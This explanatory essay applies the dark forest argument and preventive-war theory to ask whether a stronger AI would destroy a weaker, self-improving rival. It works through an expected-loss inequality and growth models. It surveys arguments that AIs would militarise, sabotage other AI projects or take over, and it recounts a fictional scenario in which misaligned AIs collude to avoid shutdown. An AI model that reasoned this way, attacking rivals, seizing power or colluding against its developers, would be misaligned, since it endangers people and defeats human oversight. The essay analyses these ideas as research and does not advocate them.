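# Preventive attack on a weaker AI rival that is expected to improve rapidly

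## What is a preventive attack, and what is the dark forest argument?

Suppose that a powerful AI system, running on hundreds of thousands of chips and pursuing its own goals, discovers another AI system on a small cluster elsewhere. The second system also has its own goals. It has perhaps a thousandth of the computing power, and it has not tried to damage the first system and could not do so. But it is improving its own software, and each version is a little better than the last at producing the next. The stronger AI could destroy the weaker AI today with little loss to itself. In a year that might be impossible, and the weaker AI might have become the more powerful of the two.

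Destroying the weaker AI today would be a preventive attack, in which one side attacks because it expects the target to become more dangerous later, even though the target poses no immediate threat. If the stronger AI does this to every rival as soon as it finds one, it follows a policy of strike on discovery. Historians and political scientists have long written about preventive attacks, mostly between states. The best-known argument for strike on discovery comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations that cannot trust one another destroy any other they find.

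### Preventive and preemptive attack

One side attacks preemptively because it believes the target is about to attack, and preventively because it fears a long-term shift in the balance of power. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory of conflict by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), makes this distinction, but politicians often use the two words as if they meant the same thing.

Israel's strike on Egyptian forces on 5 June 1967 is the standard example of preemption. According to the encyclopedia entry *Preemptive Strike*, Israeli leaders believed that Egypt was poised to attack and that the attack would be too dangerous to absorb. The definition depends on what the attacker believed, so the strike counts as preemptive even if Egypt had no such plan.

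Israel's assault on Iran in June 2025 is an example of a preventive attack. According to the news site Noon Post, Israel justified it as an effort to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, which Iran did not yet have. Israeli leaders routinely call such strikes preemptive, a label with obvious appeal because it sounds like self-defence. The same article reports that the political scientist Stacie Goddard thinks these strikes often look more like preventive war.

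Preemption and prevention also arise under different conditions. Baliga and Sjöström point out that preemption requires that striking first brings an advantage, or at least that the attacker thinks so. A side that could take the first blow and still win has no need to hurry. A preventive attacker, however, can be certain that the target won't attack this year or next. It worries about a power shift, meaning a change over time in each side's chance of winning a fight, combined with the lack of any deal that would still hold after the shift (theorists call this the commitment problem). Baliga and Sjöström call the spiral of mutual fear of a first strike a Hobbesian trap, and the attack on a rising rival a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who traced a great war to Sparta's fear of a growing Athens.

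In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer draws the line more finely by contrasting his criteria with those of the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel. Vattel looked for earlier signs of rapacity and ambition, an increase in power, and a refusal to give guarantees about the future. Walzer requires current and particular signs, actual preparation for war, and a present danger that is getting worse. He is concerned with whether an attack is just, not whether it benefits the attacker, but his criteria can also be used to classify the opening case. The weaker AI is gaining power, which is one of Vattel's signs, but it shows none of Walzer's, so an attack on it would be preventive, whatever the stronger AI might call it.

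### Liu Cixin's argument

The novel is the second part of a trilogy that began with *The Three-Body Problem*. It proposes that everyone is hiding as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other intelligent life if such life is likely to be common. Similar ideas had appeared earlier. The astronomer David Brin discussed "deadly probes", machines that wipe out young civilisations, in a 1983 survey of the paradox, and Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) describes a galaxy in which planets that draw attention to themselves are destroyed.

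Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, the opening of the English edition, has an ageing astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, suggest a new field to a younger man, Luo Ji, who has drifted from astronomy into sociology. She calls it cosmic sociology and wants him to build it as Euclid built geometry, from a few axioms. Luo Ji objects that nobody could do surveys or experiments in such a field. Her reply is that his results will then be purely theoretical. She gives him two axioms, names two further concepts that he will need, and leaves without explaining them. He works out the rest later in the book. Put together, the premises are these:

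1. Survival comes first. In Ye's words, "Survival is the primary need of civilization." The software researcher Changkun Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the argument, reads this as a strict ranking: a civilisation prefers any outcome in which it survives to any outcome in which it does not, whatever else differs between them. No amount of trade or friendship can then make up for extinction.

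2. Civilisations keep expanding, while the total matter in the universe stays constant. One civilisation's growth must sooner or later squeeze the others. That makes them competitors even if none of them bears the others any ill will.

3. A chain of suspicion links any two civilisations. Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, an essay on the trilogy and its political readers, spells it out level by level. Civilisation A cannot tell whether B is benevolent or malicious. Nor can A tell whether B thinks that A is benevolent, or whether B thinks that A thinks that B is, and so on upwards. Talking does not help, because a malicious civilisation would send exactly the same friendly message as a benevolent one.

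4. Technology can explode. A backward civilisation may leap ahead suddenly and unpredictably, so its weakness today puts no ceiling on its strength tomorrow. In Discover Magazine's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*, Jeremy Hsu gives the consequence in plain terms: a strong civilisation has to treat a weak one as a potential "ticking time bomb".

Luo Ji concludes that a civilisation should hide and should destroy any other whose position it learns. The passage that gives the book its title, quoted in Goodreads' *The Dark Forest Quotes*, compares each civilisation to an armed hunter creeping through the trees. If he finds other life, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them". Liu includes "a delicate infant" among the kinds of life the hunter might find.

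The dark forest argument doesn't require any civilisation to be wicked. Zhang notes how closely it follows neorealism, a school of international relations that explains states' behaviour by their situation (no world government, no certainty about anyone's intentions) and treats their internal politics and morals as irrelevant. Luo Ji says of the civilisations, "They're all identical." Zhang also objects that many readers take one of the most pessimistic readings of the universe in a science fiction series as a guide to social reality. That objection is fair, but the argument is explicit enough that we can still check whether it is valid.

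### What the technological explosion adds

If technology improved slowly and steadily, and the rest of the dark forest argument stayed the same, a strong civilisation could safely leave a weak one alone and monitor it. A civilisation a thousand years behind today would still be roughly a thousand years behind a century from now. The weak civilisation might well be hostile, but it would not yet have the weapons to do harm. It would eventually want more matter, but the strong civilisation could deal with that then, from a position about as good as the one it holds now. If the gap started to close, the strong civilisation would have time to notice and act.

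One scene in the novel shows what suspicion can lead to without a technological explosion. As Zhang retells it, five human spaceships have escaped the destruction of Earth's fleet. Their commanders realise that each ship's best chance of survival is to attack the others, and that none of them can know what the others intend. One ship is hit a few seconds before it would have opened fire. Each ship can already destroy the others, so this is preemption in a Hobbesian trap. If one ship were an unarmed lifeboat, the others might still want its supplies, but they would not have to fear its first shot. They would have reason to fear the lifeboat only if it might turn into a warship overnight.

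Ou combines the two sources of danger in one formula. Let *p* be the probability that the other party is hostile now. Let *γ* be the probability that a party which is not hostile now turns into a lethal threat before anyone can check on it. The probability *π* that the other party is a threat is then

*π* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *γ*).

If *p* is 10% and *γ* is 20%, *π* is 28%. Even if *p* were zero, so that no civilisation meant any harm today, *π* would still be 20%. When the other party is too weak to hurt anyone, it cannot do damage until it has grown, even if it is already hostile. All of the danger therefore depends on growth, including the part that the formula assigns to *p*. If a sudden leap can be ruled out, the strong side has nothing to fear while the other party is still weak.

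Ou points out that using *π* as the chance that the other side will strike assumes that a civilisation which becomes able to destroy another also becomes willing to. The explosion premise concerns only ability. The chain of suspicion does not justify the assumption either, because it establishes only that nobody can rule out willingness.

The premise is also about relative speed. In Ou's version, capability can multiply in far less time than a message takes to go out and come back. Suppose the two civilisations are 50 light-years apart. The strong one sees the weak one as it was 50 years ago, and a strike would take at least another 50 years to arrive. The weak one therefore has at least a century to develop between the moment observed and the moment the strike lands. If a civilisation can get from steam engines to weapons that destroy stars within that century, waiting for clear evidence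 means waiting too long. The strong civilisation could safely watch for most of the development period if it lasted ten thousand years.

Whether the conclusion follows from the premises is a matter of dispute. The two axioms do not yield it by themselves. Ou shows this by describing situations in which both axioms hold and peace is still possible:

- civilisations can verify one another's intentions;
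- some higher power enforces treaties;
- defence is so much easier than attack that first strikes fail;
- the parties deal with one another so often that the prospect of retaliation keeps them in line.

The novel's universe excludes these escapes, partly through the chain of suspicion and partly through distance. The economics writer Noah Smith rejects the whole argument in Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest Hypothesis is absurd*. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the computer scientist Harvey Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the problem and found that they reached different answers. According to one, the lack of communication at first contact may push both sides into a Hobbesian trap. According to another, seeing one neighbour should suggest that many others are unseen and that some mechanism keeps them all from attacking, in which case the two sides need not fall into the trap. Ten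 of the sixteen assume that the parties know exactly who else is out there, which is a strong assumption for a dark forest, where others are hidden.

### From civilisations to AI systems

The structure of the argument does not depend on stars or aliens. In Dam's version, any agent that has located another nearby can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. This choice arises wherever agents can harm one another without being sure who else is present, as in Dam's example of an open network of autonomous agents. Some details of the novel do not apply to AI, though. Two AI systems on the same planet can exchange messages in a fraction of a second. If one makes a leap before the other can respond, the delay must have a cause other than the speed of light, such as the time it takes to find a hidden system or to understand what it has become.

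The AI counterpart of the technological explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved versions are better at this work. Designing a faster chip does not make a company's engineers smarter, whereas a better AI system can take over the design work from the system that designed it. If each round of improvement is faster or larger than the last, writers on the subject call the result an intelligence explosion. How fast AI systems can improve in this way is contested.

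The rivals in the opening case also have goals of their own. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on the dangers of advanced AI, considers it likely that such systems will have their own goals, unlike earlier technology. It warns that a country that builds one to gain power over others may therefore find the strategy fundamentally flawed. Misalignment usually refers to a mismatch between an AI and people, but two misaligned AIs can also have goals that differ from each other as much as from their developers' goals. Each may then have reason to suspect the other.

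The danger for the stronger AI is that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term to mean enough military advantage "to effectively take over the world". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how a state can calm adversaries who fear such a lead, describes AI systems that would let their owner "easily trample" the others.

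Writing about states already connects these ideas. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage. It gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, but says they would be especially likely to risk war if the other side's leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

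*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that the first AI to reach superintelligence does not automatically gain a decisive strategic advantage. A small lead is usually not enough. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, but that lead did not let it dominate. A large lead takes time to use, and a rival under attack may find ways to resist in the meantime. So the stronger AI in the opening case may be a thousand times larger than its rival and still be unable to count on staying ahead. The weaker AI's growth is a threat to it only because its lead is not secure.

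## Why would a strong AI attack a rival that is harmless today?

A stronger AI with an insecure lead has something to fear from a weaker one, but an attack is worthwhile only if the stronger AI also cares enough about what it could lose and would lose less by attacking than by leaving its rival alone. Several writers have argued that AI systems would fight their rivals early. Most of them consider two AIs of similar strength, or one AI that wants to rule the world, so only part of their reasoning applies to a strong AI that finds a harmless one. They all assume certain goals and work out how an AI with those goals would behave, and none offers experimental evidence.

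### Who has argued that AI systems would fight early

The fullest treatment is Turchin and Denkenberger's book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They start from the older idea that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Writers on AI call these convergent goals. Turchin and Denkenberger add militarisation to the list, by which they mean building the means to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiating.

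Turchin and Denkenberger's argument applies only to an AI whose goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole surface of the Earth. Examples are an AI that wants as many happy people as possible and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Either will sooner or later want something that another AI, a government or its own developers are using for another purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger think stopping other AI teams would probably be more urgent for such an AI than disarming states, because other AIs may be much harder to fight.

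They then extend the argument to AIs with any goals. They argue that an AI that does not seek dominance will lose to one that does, unless it adopts military goals until it has won, much as civilians put on uniform in wartime. This assumes that someone is already fighting for dominance. They add that an AI that does not seek dominance would probably have little effect on world events and could be ignored. That is a reason to leave some weak rivals alone, if the stronger AI can identify them.

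Militarisation does not have to lead to an attack, either. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an AI might arm itself to improve its bargaining position, and that two AIs unable to verify each other's goals might end up in a cold war. Attacking a rival as soon as it is discovered is a much more extreme policy than either of these.

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that when two AIs are each planning to take over, the longer one prepares, the likelier it is that the other moves first. Without such a rival, the usual assumption is that an AI would wait until it had a decisive strategic advantage, since acting sooner only risks failure. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance after a year of preparation, but that there is a 90%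 chance of the other AI acting within the year and ruining the plan. Waiting then gives it a 4% chance overall, so it does better to act today. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems make such early bids, each because it suspects that another is more capable. The full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala 2019), warns that an AI could cause a catastrophe with only a "major strategic advantage", which falls short of complete domination.

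Sotala's desperate AIs are mostly trying to take over from humans, though, and his reasoning applies at least as strongly to the weaker side. An AI that is far ahead can take its time preparing unless it expects a rival to catch up. Another of his scenarios is closer to the opening case. In it, a company's strategic-advice AI writes code that finds and quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until the company dominates the world. Nothing in the scenario suggests that those projects had threatened anyone.

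The remaining arguments come from blogs and forums. The most formal is a draft that the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted for comment, on whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future. In their simplest model, the leading AI attacks as soon as it can and the laggard defends as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the laggard's delay plus the time the laggard needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the laggard is 60 days behind, the defence is ready only after 63 days and the attack succeeds. If an attack takes 30 days and the laggard is only 15 days behind, the defence is ready after 18 days and the attack fails. The model assumes that both AIs know which of them is ahead and that they cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

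The other posts are more informal, and they disagree about where the motive to attack comes from:

- A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer who calls the subject speculation, argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities about as broad as a human's) would eliminate rivals before they became threats. Nobody programs this AI to preserve itself. The drive emerges because an AI can do its task better if nothing is able to challenge it.
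- In another version of the same essay, A. Nobody has people build AGIs specifically to hunt other AGIs. That is a different claim, because the hostility is then part of the design and the hunter needs no fear of the target's growth.
- *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that AGIs obey their owners. Once many people own one that can improve itself, the essay argues, they face a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. The goals that matter here are the owners' goals.
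- *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), also speculative by its own description, takes the viewpoint of an AI that wants to control everything and must therefore cripple rivals that may be only slightly behind. To pull away from them, it must be able to double its capability in much less time than the length of its lead. If training a successor takes three to six months, an AI with a few months' lead will complete only one or two rounds before the others catch up.

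A. Nobody also argues that a single AI determined to destroy the others would end all cooperation, because every other AI would then have to attack first. This does not follow, because AIs that preferred to cooperate could join forces against the aggressor, and attacking one another would only weaken them against it.

### The argument as an inequality

Suppose that the stronger AI has to choose today between striking the weaker AI and leaving it alone for good. (It could also watch and strike later, which calls for a different calculation.) Seven quantities matter:

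- *s* is the chance that the strike succeeds.
- *P* is the chance that the weaker AI overtakes the stronger one if left alone.
- *m* is the chance that, having overtaken it, the weaker AI destroys or subdues it.
- *V* is what the stronger AI would then lose.
- *C* is the direct cost of the strike.
- *E* is the expected loss from revealing itself to others.
- *R* is the further loss if the strike fails, for example through retaliation.

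If the stronger AI does nothing, its expected loss is *P* × *m* × *V*. If it strikes, it pays *C* + *E* whatever happens. The strike fails with probability 1 − *s*, and then the stronger AI also suffers *R* and still faces the original danger. Striking is therefore the better choice if

*P* × *m* × *V* > *C* + *E* + (1 − *s*) × (*R* + *P* × *m* × *V*).

Collecting the terms in *V* on the left gives

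***s* × *P* × *m* × *V* > *C* + *E* + (1 − *s*) × *R*.**

The left side is the danger the strike is expected to remove, and the right side is what the attacker is expected to lose by striking.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the same comparison in more general terms. In their version, the leader attacks if the utilities of victory and failure, each weighted by its probability, add up to more than the utility of not attacking. They note that one drawback of not attacking is that the laggard may eventually surpass the leader and attack it. The inequality represents that risk with two terms, *P* and *m*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also observe that if a failed attack leaves the attacker no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success justifies an attack. This corresponds to setting *C*, *E* and *R* to zero, which makes the right side of the inequality zero. The stronger AI should then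 strike whenever *P* is above zero, however slowly the weaker AI is growing.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the terms on the right side matter. If *s* = 0.8, *P* = 0.3, *m* = 0.5 and *V* = 100, the left side is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 12. The dark forest argument assumes, in effect, that a strike takes few resources, that nobody can trace it and that a failed strike brings no retaliation. With *C* = 1 and *E* = *R* = 0, the right side is 1, which strongly favors striking. Striking would still be favored if the weaker AI had only a 3% chance of overtaking, since the left side would then be 1.2.

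If *C* = 2, *E* = 8 and *R* = 30 instead, the right side becomes 2 + 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 16, and a strike is no longer worthwhile, even though the weaker AI is as dangerous as before. The table keeps *s*, *m* and *V* fixed and shows how likely the weaker AI must be to overtake the stronger one for a strike to be worthwhile.

| Invented costs | Right side | Striking pays if *P* is above |
|---|---|---|
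| *C* = 1, *E* = 0, *R* = 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| *C* = 1, *E* = 0, *R* = 30 | 7 | 17.5% |
| *C* = 1, *E* = 8, *R* = 0 | 9 | 22.5% |
| *C* = 2, *E* = 8, *R* = 30 | 16 | 40% |

The dark forest argument therefore depends on near-zero strike costs as much as on fast growth, though its defenders usually stress the growth. A technological explosion that raised *P* from 3% to 30% would multiply the left side by ten, while going from the lowest strike cost in the table to the highest multiplies the right side by sixteen.

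A higher chance of success, *s*, affects both sides of the inequality because it increases the danger a strike is expected to remove and reduces the expected harm from failure. With the higher losses and *P* at 30%, striking is worthwhile once *s* rises above about 89%. At 95%, the left side is 14.25 and the right side is 11.5. Two AIs with the same goals and fears could therefore reach opposite decisions because one was slightly more confident of success. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's warning that war is always harder than expected, and add that a young AI short of time could make mistakes. If it overestimates *s*, it may strike when the true chance of success is too low to justify doing so.

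An AI that cared only about survival could still have reason not to strike. If nothing can make up for extinction, as on Ou's reading of Liu's first axiom, then *V* = 100 is far too low and *C* no longer matters, because it measures only the resources used. *E* and *R* still matter, because exposure and failure can also be fatal. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a third party, alerted by the strike, destroys the stronger AI, and a 30% chance that a failed strike leads to its destruction. Striking would then remove a 12% risk of destruction but create a risk of about 14% (8%, plus 30% of the one-in-five chance that the strike fails).

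Setting *E* to zero treats attacking as safe, which is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the dark forest argument, in which civilisations should hide. Noahpinion raises the related question of who would do the exterminating if everyone is hiding and biding their time. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a short blog post that applies Liu's idea to artificial superintelligences, concludes that they would lie low. An AI that expected others to attack it on sight would avoid gathering many resources, and the fear of attack would work as a form of mutual deterrence.

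The stronger AI in the opening case has hundreds of thousands of chips, so it has presumably given up on hiding. A strike would still show others, possibly including a more powerful AI, that it was willing to destroy a rival that had done nothing to it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that an AI is less likely to attack and more likely to spend its effort on defence when it is unsure whether it is in the lead, and that a larger number of AIs has the same effect.

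### Does the AI care enough to fight?

In practice, *V* depends on what the stronger AI wants, and *m* depends mostly on what the weaker one wants. Arguments for early fighting tend to assume that both are high. Turchin and Denkenberger base this assumption on unbounded goals, and A. Nobody bases it on a drive for survival that develops from almost any task.

An AI with unbounded goals also has a motive that the inequality leaves out. It wants the chips and electricity its rival is using, even if the rival will never grow. In the opening case, these amount to only about a thousandth of what the stronger AI already has, so a strike would be worth little to it unless the weaker AI were a future threat.

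Goals can be modest because they end soon. If the stronger AI wants only to finish a research project by December, it loses nothing when a rival overtakes it the following March. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest designing AIs with a high discount rate, so that they value distant events much less than near ones. Suppose the stronger AI values each year half as much as the year before, and the weaker AI would need three years to become dangerous. *V* falls from 100 to 12.5, and with the other invented numbers unchanged, the left side falls from 12 to 1.5. The losses from a strike come immediately, so discounting hardly reduces them. The AI would be far from willing to strike if those losses were 16, but it would still strike if they were 1.

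A satiable AI, which wants a fixed amount of something and has no use for more, may still attack a rival preventively to protect what it already has. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose giving AIs a bounded utility function, meaning a ceiling on how good any outcome can be, so that an AI would gain little from ruling alone compared with sharing power. That is a good reason to expect less conquest, but an AI that is content with a single data centre still loses everything it wants if a rival takes the data centre. It may even be more willing to attack than an insatiable AI, because once its needs are met, its spare resources have no better use than security, so *C* is close to zero.

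Satiability does more to prevent an attack when the weaker AI has it. A rival that wanted only its small cluster and a supply of mathematical problems would have little reason to subdue anyone, even after overtaking everyone. If that reduced *m* from 0.5 to 0.05, the left side would fall from 12 to 1.2. Some risk would remain because the contented rival might come to fear the stronger AI and strike to protect its cluster. The stronger AI may also have no way to confirm that the rival is content, which is the chain of suspicion again. In the dark forest, where attacking sets the stronger AI back by 1, it should still strike, because 1.2 is greater than 1.

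Compatible goals reduce *V*. If both AIs want a cure for the same disease, and neither cares who finds it, the stronger one loses little when the other takes over. If it values a world run by its rival at 90 and a world it runs itself at 100, *V* is only 10. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that two AIs with identical goals could agree that one should switch off, and that two whose goals agree in the main details could merge or cooperate. But they worry about deceit, because an AI could fake the source code it shows as proof of its goals.

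Even AIs with conflicting goals might find each other useful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which an American AI called Agent-4 secretly pursues its own goals and fears that its developer will shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which brings it into contact with Deep-1, a less capable Chinese AI that is also misaligned. Deep-1 controls the computers that run the copy and could leave it switched off. Instead, the two combine hundreds of thousands of their running copies into one interdependent organisation, so that neither can easily betray the other. Agent-4 gains computing power and an ally, and Deep-1 gains better algorithms.

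A story cannot show how likely such a merger is, but this one points to something missing from the inequality. If the stronger AI benefits from having the rival around, the lost benefit belongs on the right side with the other downsides of striking. Even a small cluster could have something to offer an AI a thousand times its size. If it is improving fast enough to be frightening, it has probably found a better way to improve, which the stronger AI would want to learn. The rivals with the highest *P* may therefore be the ones most worth trading with. The stronger AI could also try to take the method by force. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 2016 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents trade only as long as trade brings them more than force would. But destroying the rival at once could destroy the method too.

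Turchin and Denkenberger's argument about competition suggests that the stronger AI is unlikely to have modest goals, since AIs that want little will tend to stay small while ambitious ones grow. That is a fair inference if the stronger AI acquired its hundreds of thousands of chips itself. If its developers gave it the chips, its size is evidence of their ambitions and much weaker evidence of its own.

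## Can a weaker AI overtake a stronger one?

The case for an early strike depends on *P*, the chance that the weaker AI overtakes the stronger one if left alone. The weaker AI's fast growth does not by itself make *P* high, because the stronger AI is probably improving too. If both double their capability every year, the weaker one will never catch up. The stronger side's growth gets little attention in the dark forest argument, in which the backward civilisation leaps ahead while the advanced one, in effect, stands still.

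### Two AIs that follow the same law of growth

Models of self-improvement usually make an AI's speed of progress depend on the capability it already has. If *X* is capability, in arbitrary units, and *t* is time, a simple version is

d*X*/d*t* = *X*ʳ.

The exponent *r* sets how much an AI's existing capability speeds up its progress. If *r* is 1, an AI that is twice as capable progresses twice as fast. If *r* is 2, it progresses four times as fast, and if *r* is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast. In the table, the stronger AI starts at 100, the weaker one starts at 25, and both follow the same law.

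| *r* | Stronger AI | Weaker AI | Ratio | Time the weaker AI needs to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 at *t* = 20 | 225 | falls from 4 to 1.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 272 at *t* = 1 | 68 | stays at 4 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1,000 at *t* = 0.009 | 32 | rises from 4 to 31 | 0.03 |

With *r* = 0.5, the weaker AI closes much of the gap in relative terms, although the absolute difference grows from 75 to 175 units. With *r* = 2, the stronger AI's capability becomes infinite at *t* = 0.01, when the weaker AI is still near 33. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. The equation would stop fitting before capability became infinite, but it could still describe much of the growth.

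The weaker AI never gets ahead, whatever the value of *r*. When it reaches 100, it is where the stronger AI started, and from there it needs exactly as long as the stronger AI did to reach each later level. It retraces its rival's path with a fixed delay. Ord gives a formula for the time an AI takes to climb from one level to another, and applying it to the two starting points gives the delay:

delay = ∫ d*X*/*X*ʳ, from *X* = 25 to *X* = 100.

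The same reasoning applies whenever an AI's rate of progress depends only on its present capability. So a weaker AI cannot overtake a stronger one through recursive self-improvement, however fast, if both improve themselves in the same way.

The ratios in the table depend on the choice of units. In Ord's example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. A gap can therefore stay constant on one scale and widen on another. Which AI is ahead, and by how many months, is the same on any scale, so a lead in months is easier to interpret than a lead in points.

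If *r* is above 1, the weaker AI has more reason to worry than the stronger one. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement is dangerous partly because it would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. The weaker AI might then want to attack before it falls hopelessly behind, like Sotala's desperate AIs, but it would have less to attack with. A stronger AI that attacked in these conditions would be destroying a rival that was losing ground despite growing quickly. A rapid shift in either direction also makes it harder for the two to keep a deal.

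### How explosive could the growth be?

Ord argues that reaching infinite capability in a finite time is much harder than the equation suggests. The equation treats progress as continuous, but an AI has to design and train a better successor before that successor can start work on the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, even a single day, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are. To reach infinity, the rounds would have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fitted into a finite time.

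He illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling in speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. But if no doubling can take less than a month, growth settles after not quite four years at one doubling a month, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

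A follower would still fall far behind. If two AIs are on this path six months apart, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2 during the first doubling. Once the leader has been doubling every month for half a year, it is ahead by a factor of 64.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite. If d*X*/d*t* = *X* log *X*, the leader in the earlier example goes from 4 times its rival's capability to about 43 times by *t* = 1. Ord regards this kind of growth as the default when the feedback is strong and the generation time cannot shrink to zero. He also expects progress to reach a ceiling eventually. If the ceiling is the same for both AIs, a lead could grow enormously and then nearly disappear once the leader reaches the ceiling, but the follower would never be in front.

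The value of a lead therefore depends on how long it is compared with the period of fast growth. Nick Bostrom makes this comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one begins. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it together without any of them getting far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either result. The example with *r* = 2 is an extreme case of a fast takeoff, since the weaker AI is 0.03 units of time behind and the stronger one needs only 0.01 to finish.

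Bostrom's comparison also suggests when the stronger AI has good reason to fear being overtaken. It may be stronger only because it has more chips, and it may not have started improving itself. If takeoff is fast and the weaker AI starts improving itself first, an advantage that took years to build could disappear within weeks, perhaps before the stronger AI noticed.

Whether such a takeoff would happen is disputed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported, and that the defences by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) and by Bostrom do not overcome the case for scepticism. Ord does not answer this objection, because he examines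 what an intelligence explosion would require and leaves open whether those requirements can be met.

One reason for scepticism is that research tends to get harder as it goes on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which a 1% larger stock of ideas raises the rate of new discoveries by well under 1%. Steady progress in these industries therefore requires more and more research effort. In the equation above, this means *r* is below 1.

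AI research has a second feedback loop, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add the two loops together. They describe each link by the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself, without extra people or chips, if

(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

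With invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.78, and growth slows down unless people keep adding resources. If AI becomes more useful in research, raising the 0.8 to 1.3, the sum is 1.08 and growth speeds up. The sum plays the same role as *r*, so a modest change in the usefulness of AI could move the race from the first row of the table towards the last.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to this threshold. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For the acceleration to sustain itself, one extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that one point made it about 9% more productive in the period since coding agents became available. They describe the calculation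 as back-of-the-envelope, but find that the effect has been getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even that might be narrow. AI systems could get much better at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, without improving as much at other things. A weaker AI that overtook its rival at tuning code would not necessarily be able to win a conflict. The stronger AI might also misjudge its rival's future progress because, as Ord points out, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how growth continues.

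### How often has the lead changed hands?

The lead in AI has changed often. If AI companies all followed one law of growth, the first to lead would have stayed ahead. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced Epoch AI's analysis of which model had the highest score on its index at each point from March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

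These figures overstate how often one company overtook another, because they count every change of leading model, even when both models come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to OpenAI's o1, and GPT-5 led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. That difference is far smaller than the margin of error, and Epoch AI notes that several leads would last longer if only statistically significant changes counted. But in some cases, including the end of GPT-4's lead, another company's model did take first place.

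Developers further behind have had much less success. Another comparison by Epoch AI, which includes models released as late as December 2025, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. They improved enormously over nearly three years without overtaking the American models, much like the weaker AI in the equations, although their delay varied.

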